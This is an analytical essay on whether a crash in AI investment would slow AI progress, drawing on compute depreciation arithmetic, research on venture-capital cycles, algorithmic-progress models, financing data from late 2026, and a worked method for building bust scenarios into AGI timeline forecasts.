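When AI spending was much lower than it is now, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that AI shares could crash while the technology kept advancing. He thought a sell-off might happen if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. If AI share prices halved, his timeline might lengthen by a couple of years, because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money.

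A reader replied that this understated the danger. Computing power and methods have improved exponentially because investment and the number of people in the field have grown exponentially, and a bust would interrupt both. By contrast, the reader argued, a fall in Apple's share price would have done little to slow the next iPhone, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

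Todd agreed that a large, lasting cut in spending on computing would slow AI a lot, but gave two reasons why a crash might not cause one. The biggest cloud companies earn steady revenue from other businesses, so they can keep building when their shares fall. Past spending also has effects for years, so if companies cut back today, the shortage might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. Because of this delay, the reader came to think a spiral of lower investment and weaker AI was less likely. But Todd conceded that the steady revenue argument is weaker than it was, because companies now borrow more to pay for computing and spend much more relative to what they earn.

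A simple calculation partly supports Todd on the delay, since past spending would protect AI from a short slump but not from a long one. If chips last four years, and the computing power sold each year had been growing 2.5-fold before sales halved and stayed there, the total in use would still rise by 27% in the first year, 17% in the second and 4% in the third, because the new chips would replace much smaller batches from early in the boom. In the fourth year the total would fall by a fifth, as the boom's biggest batch wore out.

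One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects even less damage. In the commenter's more optimistic projection, models in 2031 use 200 to 400 times as much computing as those now deployed, and a bust might cut that figure by up to a factor of three. At that pace of growth, a threefold cut is about one year's progress.

### Who would keep paying?

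*Finance and AI Timelines*, a post responding to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted a longer slowdown. It argued that investors in a bear market would demand profits, so AI companies would move people and money from building an automated AI researcher to products such as customer-service agents. Progress would slow as a result. The post predicted that this pressure would come within 12 to 18 months.

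That period has passed without such a turn, mainly because revenue grew so fast. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. Profit and research also conflict less than the post assumed, since customers pay for AI that programs well and the same AI is useful for AI research. In a real bear market, though, cutting research would still be the quickest way for a company to become profitable, as a reply to the post pointed out. The reply noted that much of OpenAI's research budget goes on computing.

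Another reply suggested that if independent companies failed, leading AI work could survive inside profitable technology giants or with government money. Google is the best example, because it develops leading models and can fund them from its other businesses. Waymo similarly survived the self-driving slump of 2022 with Alphabet's money.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that after a bust, American companies would raise prices, lay off skilled staff and seek more defence contracts, while China's state-supported developers gained customers abroad. The advances of 2026 disproved its premise that language models had reached a plateau, but its argument about funding does not depend on that premise. China could not quickly replace American spending, however. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the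 world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Roman and Bertolotti recommend that governments spend more when private investors withdraw, which could shorten a slump.

### What happens to innovation when funding dries up

Research on venture capital gives some idea of which work would suffer in an AI bust. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) examined American start-ups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt. But among the companies that went public, those funded in busy periods had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations to those patents. When money is plentiful, investors seem to back riskier experiments, which fail more often but occasionally produce something better.

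*Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) examined American recessions between 1976 and 2017. Investment in young companies fell especially sharply during these recessions, and patents from venture-backed firms in those periods attracted fewer citations, were less original and had weaker links to basic science.

Both results suggest that AI would lose some of its most unusual ideas in a bust. Neither measures the effect on the largest AI companies, which spend far more than any start-up in those samples, mainly on computing. A recession also differs from a bust in one industry, when investors may have plenty of money but prefer to put it elsewhere. Neglected ideas may also survive a bust, since researchers developed neural networks with little venture capital during the AI winter of the late 1980s and 1990s.

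### Would methods keep improving?

Better methods let a company get the same performance from less computing. If methods kept improving at their usual rate during a bust, they would make up for much of the lost hardware. Researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving that fast.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which they would not. It forecasts METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Horizons depend on effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of methods. Researchers improve methods by running experiments, which also use computing, and new ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment,

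growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing,

where s measures how strongly horizons respond to effective computing, λ how much additional experiments speed up the search for methods, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth here is on a logarithmic scale, so going from fourfold a year to twofold halves it. Time horizons would then also grow half as fast.

The model holds only if s is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. A single value of s fitted the 30 data points well, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider this decisive.

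They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections. These assume continued growth and no bust, but growth in computing still slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect progress in methods to slow down. Some improvements save more computing in large models than in small ones, so part of the measured progress in methods may come from building bigger models. That part would stop if companies stopped making models bigger.

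By contrast, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expected limits on computing to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in methods to compensate. That is plausible if chips or electricity run short, but in a bust companies would have less money and might have to cut researchers and computing together. Whitfill and colleagues found that their result still holds if growth in the number of researchers slows as much as growth in computing.

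Later evidence weakens their main assumption, that computing rather than labour limits the search for better methods. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If so, additional labour does speed up progress, and AI now supplies some of that labour.

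The size of the effect is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

AI agents that do research would not lose their jobs in a bust, but they need chips to run on. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company that had to save money would still have the agents it had already built, but it would have to choose between using its chips for research and renting them to customers.

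### A worked example

Suppose that some level of ability needs 1,000 times today's effective computing. Nobody knows the real number for any important ability, and the figure serves only to show how the parts fit together. If effective computing grows by a constant factor each year, then

years needed = log(1,000) / log(yearly growth factor).

If, without a bust, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of methods grows 3-fold, the combined growth is 7.5-fold a year and the level is reached in 3.4 years. The hardware figure matches the recent growth in computing power sold worldwide, and the methods figure is slightly below the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. If a slump reduces growth to 1.2-fold for hardware and 2-fold for methods, the combined growth is 2.4-fold a year. Reaching the level then takes 7.9 years if the slump starts now and never ends, or 5.3 years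 if the slowdown begins only after two years because companies have already paid for the chips that arrive in the meantime.

The next table varies how long the slump lasts and how much it slows progress in methods. In the last row, that progress slows in the same proportion as computing, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

| Yearly gain from methods in the slump | Three-year slump, starting now | Permanent slump, starting in two years | Permanent slump, starting now |
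|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (unaffected) | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 2-fold | 5.1 years | 5.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 1.24-fold (slows with computing) | 5.8 years | 9.2 years | 17.2 years |

The length of the slump matters most. If it lasts three years, the level arrives between 4.5 and 5.8 years from now whatever happens to methods, a delay of one to two and a half years. If it is permanent and starts now, the arrival date varies by almost 12 years depending on how much methods depend on computing. If methods improve 2-fold, each year of slump delays the level by nearly seven months.

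A bust should also change long timelines more than short ones. Without a bust, a level of AI capability that needs 100 times today's effective computing would take 2.3 years to reach, and a permanent slowdown beginning after two years would delay it by about four months. The same slowdown would delay a level that needs 10,000 times today's effective computing by more than three years. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, and a bust today that took two years to affect computing would barely move it. Someone who expected the same milestone in the mid-2030s would have much more reason to revise their forecast.

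If AI is speeding up research, a slump has less time to affect progress. If the rate of growth on a logarithmic scale doubles, the 1,000-fold gain takes only 1.7 years, so a slowdown two years away would come too late to delay it. But METR's doubling concerns performance on tasks, which may not translate one for one into effective computing, and the acceleration may not last.

The example probably exaggerates how much a bust would delay AI, because spending growth is likely to slow anyway. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly AI capital spending rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, roughly 16% a year. If each dollar bought 40% more computing power every year, hardware would grow about 1.6-fold a year, not 2.5-fold. With methods still improving 3-fold a year, reaching the level would take 4.4 years even without a bust. A permanent slump starting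 now would then add 3.5 years instead of 4.5.

Errors in the starting point shift a forecast much less than errors in the growth rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of an AI whose time horizon starts at 39 minutes, doubles every 218 days, and reaches one month in about 4.8 years. If its true starting horizon were half as long, it would reach one month 218 days later, but if the horizon took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

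### Spending and borrowing in late 2026

No AI bust has occurred as of early December 2026, and funding is still rising. On 18 November Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

Computing power is also growing quickly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. His *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Demand seems strong too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that use of AI models appeared to be growing much faster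 than the supply of computing to run them.

The big technology companies are less able to absorb a shock than they were. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. They can borrow or cut other spending, but Todd's argument that steady revenue would sustain AI investment through a crash is weaker for companies that already spend more than they take in.

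Borrowing has become more complicated. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced almost $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt, which is also repaid last in a default, pays 8.5%.

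Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the near-term limit on computing. Investors had been willing to lend even before Anthropic's revenue jumped to an annual rate of more than $47 billion in May. But these guarantees protect lenders only while the guarantors can pay. A bust could hurt Anthropic and Broadcom together, so the two risks may be less separate than they look.

By autumn, lenders' fear and exasperation were "sharpening noticeably", according to Hoffman's *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026). Patience reported that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded around 15%, and that Nvidia would support such companies only after they had found their own financing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements that either side could end or that depended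 on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by the end of September 2027. If lenders withdrew now, most of the lost capacity would therefore have been due to arrive after that date, which fits Todd's estimate of the delay.

A bust could also be confined to part of the industry. Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some segments, such as speculative data-centre projects and applications with thin profits. A crash among application start-ups would do little to slow the training of leading models, but one among data-centre developers could slow it much more. Even then, the leading AI developers could keep growing for a while by taking over capacity that others gave up, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to them.

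### Writing a forecast that allows for a bust

Transformer observed that almost no existing AGI timelines allow for a slowdown in investment. A forecaster can fix this by separately stating the chance of a bust, the chance that it would cut spending on computing, and the date AGI is expected in each case.

The definition should use published figures. A forecaster might define a bust as a fall of 40% or more in a named index of AI shares by the end of 2028, and a spending cut as a fall of a quarter or more over a year in the combined capital spending of five named companies. About half of the industry booms that Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied ended in a crash of that size, which gives a rough base rate for the fall in share prices. Their study did not count how often companies also cut investment, so estimating the probability of a spending cut needs more judgement.

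Suppose a forecaster writes down the following chances of AGI by the end of 2031.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | 70% | 60% |
| Shares crash, spending holds up | 15% | 55% |
| Shares crash, spending falls | 15% | 35% |

The overall forecast is 0.70 × 60% + 0.15 × 55% + 0.15 × 35%, or 55.5%. If shares crash and nothing else is known, it drops to 45%. If later accounts show that companies kept building, it rises to 55%, and if they cut back, it falls to 35%. Writing these numbers down before a crash gives the forecaster a check against overreacting during it. Someone who started from 55.5% should not subtract the full 25 points between the first and last rows, because that figure already includes some chance of a bust.

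AI shares are more likely to crash if AI disappoints, so slow progress is more common in futures with a bust even if the bust itself does no harm. A forecast conditional on a bust is therefore different from an estimate of what the bust would cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, progress is fast in 50 and slow in 50. Shares crash in 10 of the fast futures and 30 of the slow ones, and the crashes have no effect on the technology. Progress is still slow in 75% of the futures with a crash, compared with 33% of those without one.

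Forecasters should therefore record what would count as each kind of crash. If shares fell because interest rates rose, while models kept improving and customers kept paying, forecasters should lengthen their timelines only to account for the effect on future spending. If shares fell after several new models had failed to improve on the old ones, forecasters should lengthen their timelines even if companies kept every data centre running.
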